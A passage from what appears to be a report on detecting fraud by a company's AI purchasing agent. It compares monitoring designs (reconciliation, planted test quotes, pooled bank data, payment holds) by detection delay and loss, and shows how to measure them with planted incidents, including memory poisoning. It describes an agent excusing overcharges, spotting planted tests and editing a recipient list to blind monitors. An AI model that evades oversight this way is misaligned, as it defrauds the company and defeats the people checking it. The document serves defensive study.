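The nine days for reconciliation are mostly the time that the clerk and the finance director took in the earlier example.

A test for overcharging could be a planted quote from an invented supplier offering the same lever at €6. If the agent still picks the €6.60 lever, a reviewer may suspect something, but the agent can give a plausible reason, such as quality. A test for rerouted goods is even less likely to succeed, because it would have to involve the one recipient for whom the agent ignores the permit rules.

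The figure for pooled data is based on the rise from 44 to 49 percent in Project Hertha. It is generous for front companies because Hertha left out business accounts. A colluding supplier has real goods and other customers, so its account would look much less suspicious than a front company's, and the estimate uses only a tenth of the pooled-data effect for colluding suppliers.

Each cell shows the median delay and the loss by then.

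| Design | Redirected payments | Overcharging | Rerouted goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary controls | 22 days; €120,000 | 24 months; €312,000 | 72 months; €1.44 million |
| Continuous reconciliation | 9 days; €60,000 | 24 months; €312,000 | 6.3 months; €126,000 |
| Random tests | 17 days; €90,000 | 4.7 months; €61,000 | 21 months; €412,000 |
| Pooled bank data | 22 days; €120,000 | 22 months; €282,000 | 17 months; €340,000 |
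| Hold and phone call | 1 day; €0 | 24 months; €312,000 | 72 months; €1.44 million |
| All four | 1 day; €0 | 4.6 months; €59,000 | 4.2 months; €84,000 |

For example, 1.2 relevant random tests a month, each with a 10 percent chance of catching overcharging, give a detection rate of 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.12 a month. Ordinary controls, with a median delay of 24 months, add 0.693 ÷ 24 = 0.029. The combined rate is 0.149 a month, which gives a median delay of 4.7 months.

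For redirected payments and overcharging, combining all four monitoring designs shortens the delay very little compared with using the best one alone. The company has a good reason to combine several only for rerouted goods, and the 4.2-month median for those assumes that the monitors are independent. If they all relied on a list of recipients that the agent could edit, the median could return to 72 months.

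Three weeks is too short for pooled bank data to help much against redirected payments. But a bank can catch this scheme without other banks' data. In a case described by the Indiana Office of Inspector General (2018), a bank noticed that the state was paying a supplier's money into a personal account, told the state treasurer and stopped the payment.

### A hold can save money without detecting anything

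The hold's clear advantage against redirected payments comes from the phone call. If nobody called and the bank released each payment to the new account after four business days, the supplier would still complain on day 22, so detection would come no sooner. But the bank would still be holding the fourth payment, made on day 21, so the loss would fall from €120,000 to €90,000.

A hold of 23 days would save all four payments but would not detect the fraud any earlier. It would also make every honest supplier with a new account wait more than three weeks for its money, so the phone call is much less disruptive.

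| Scheme | Ranking by delay | Ranking by loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redirected payments, if someone calls | Hold, reconciliation, tests, pooled data | Same |
| Redirected payments, if nobody calls | Reconciliation, tests; hold and pooled data have no effect | Reconciliation; tests and hold tie; pooled data has no effect |
| Overcharging | Tests, pooled data; the others have no effect | Same |
| Rerouted goods | Reconciliation, pooled data, tests; hold has no effect | Same |

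Holding a payment works much better than trying to recover the money later. British businesses got back 38 percent of what they lost to redirected payments in 2025. Indiana did much better, recovering $216,837 of diverted payments and losing $94,894, according to a report by the Indiana Office of Inspector General (2020). The insurer Coalition says that whether a victim gets anything back often depends on the first 48 hours. Reconciliation that takes nine days would miss that window for the first payment.

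Even a 48-hour delay is too long for instant payments. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix. When payment firms let every payment through, thieves passed the money on after a median of three minutes, and victims permanently lost 78.5 percent of the stolen money.

In the same simulation, matching analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrive cut the share of alerts that expired before anyone read them from 51.8 to 2.1 percent, with no extra working hours. The bicycle maker could similarly have its agent submit payments to new accounts in the morning, when the clerk is there to make the calls.

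### The inputs that change the ranking

The most uncertain inputs do not change how the designs rank against overcharging and rerouted goods, because ordinary controls add the same detection rate to every design, whether they take four or 67 months to catch an overcharge. The choice of baseline also affects the delay less once the company adopts all four designs. Across the baselines, the delay then ranges from 2.3 to 5.2 months for overcharging and from 1.8 to 4.3 months for rerouted goods. These ranges exclude uncertainty about the designs themselves.

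Redirected payments are different because the supplier will complain at a roughly predictable time. If the complaint comes within five days, reconciliation and tests no longer help much, and only the phone call makes a clear difference.

Three inputs can change which design comes first:

- **Whether someone makes the phone call before the hold ends.** Without the call, reconciliation becomes the best design against redirected payments.
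- **The chance that a planted quote exposes overcharging.** The four designs leave out the running price score from quality control. Tuned to a 10 percent overcharge, it would need about 30 weekly orders, or seven months, if honest prices follow a bell curve. It would beat planted quotes if their chance of success fell from 10 percent to below about 6, for example because the agent recognised half of them as tests.
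- **The chance that comparing recipients exposes a rerouted shipment.** Below about 3 percent per shipment, pooled bank data becomes the best design against rerouted goods.

All three are assumed, and no public source will supply them, because they depend on the company's own staff, suppliers and records.

### Replacing guesses with planted incidents

An operator can measure these inputs by staging an attack on itself. In a planted incident, a small team secretly does what an outside attacker would do, such as putting a false account number in the agent's memory, and records how long the rest of the company takes to notice. The operator owns the false account, so no money leaves the company. Unlike a test transaction, a planted incident measures the whole response, including the time the clerk takes to read the alert and the manager takes to suspend the agent.

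Suppose the bicycle maker plants 40 redirected payments and ends each incident after 30 days. Staff catch 30 of them, which ran for 240 days in total, and the other ten run for the full 300 days. The hazard rate is then

30 ÷ (240 + 300) = 0.056 a day

That gives a median of about 12.5 days. The margin of error depends on how many incidents staff catch, not on how many the team plants.

| Incidents caught | The true median probably lies between |
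| --- | --- |
| 10 | About half and twice the estimate |
| 30 | 30 percent below and 43 percent above the estimate |
| 100 | 18 percent below and 22 percent above the estimate |

Thirty catches per scheme are enough for a usable estimate, which here would range from about nine to 18 days. Thirty catches with each of two designs are also roughly enough to show that one is better if it works twice as fast. If detection depends on a supplier's complaint or another event with a fixed date, the operator should also report the share caught within a week, because the formula assumes a constant detection rate.

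When a scheme takes longer to detect, the team has to plant more incidents to get enough catches. With random tests in place and a median detection time of 4.7 months, staff would catch only 36 percent of planted overcharges within three months, so the team would have to plant about 83 to get 30 catches.

The three inputs that change the ranking need different numbers of planted tests. If employees make the phone call in all of 30 planted account changes, the operator can be fairly confident that they skip it less than 10 percent of the time. If comparing recipients exposes 10 percent of rerouted shipments, the operator would need about 75 planted shipments to show that the chance is above 3 percent. The operator would need more than 200 planted quotes to distinguish a 10 percent success rate from a 6 percent one.

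An operator can use software to estimate much of that last number. Srivastava and Paul built gordonguard, a tool that replays overcharging sellers against an operator's own agent offline, without an account or any spending. The operator could run hundreds of replays and have reviewers judge a sample of the results. Replays show how the agent and the software react, but the operator still needs live incidents to find out how long an alert sits unread.

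Planted shipments need more care, because a false customs declaration is illegal even as a test. The team should use harmless goods and stop each shipment at the warehouse door, before anyone files the customs paperwork. It should also warn the bank about the planted payments and spread incidents over nights, weekends and holidays. The incidents must differ from one another, because thirty copies of the same false note would measure only one weakness, however precisely.
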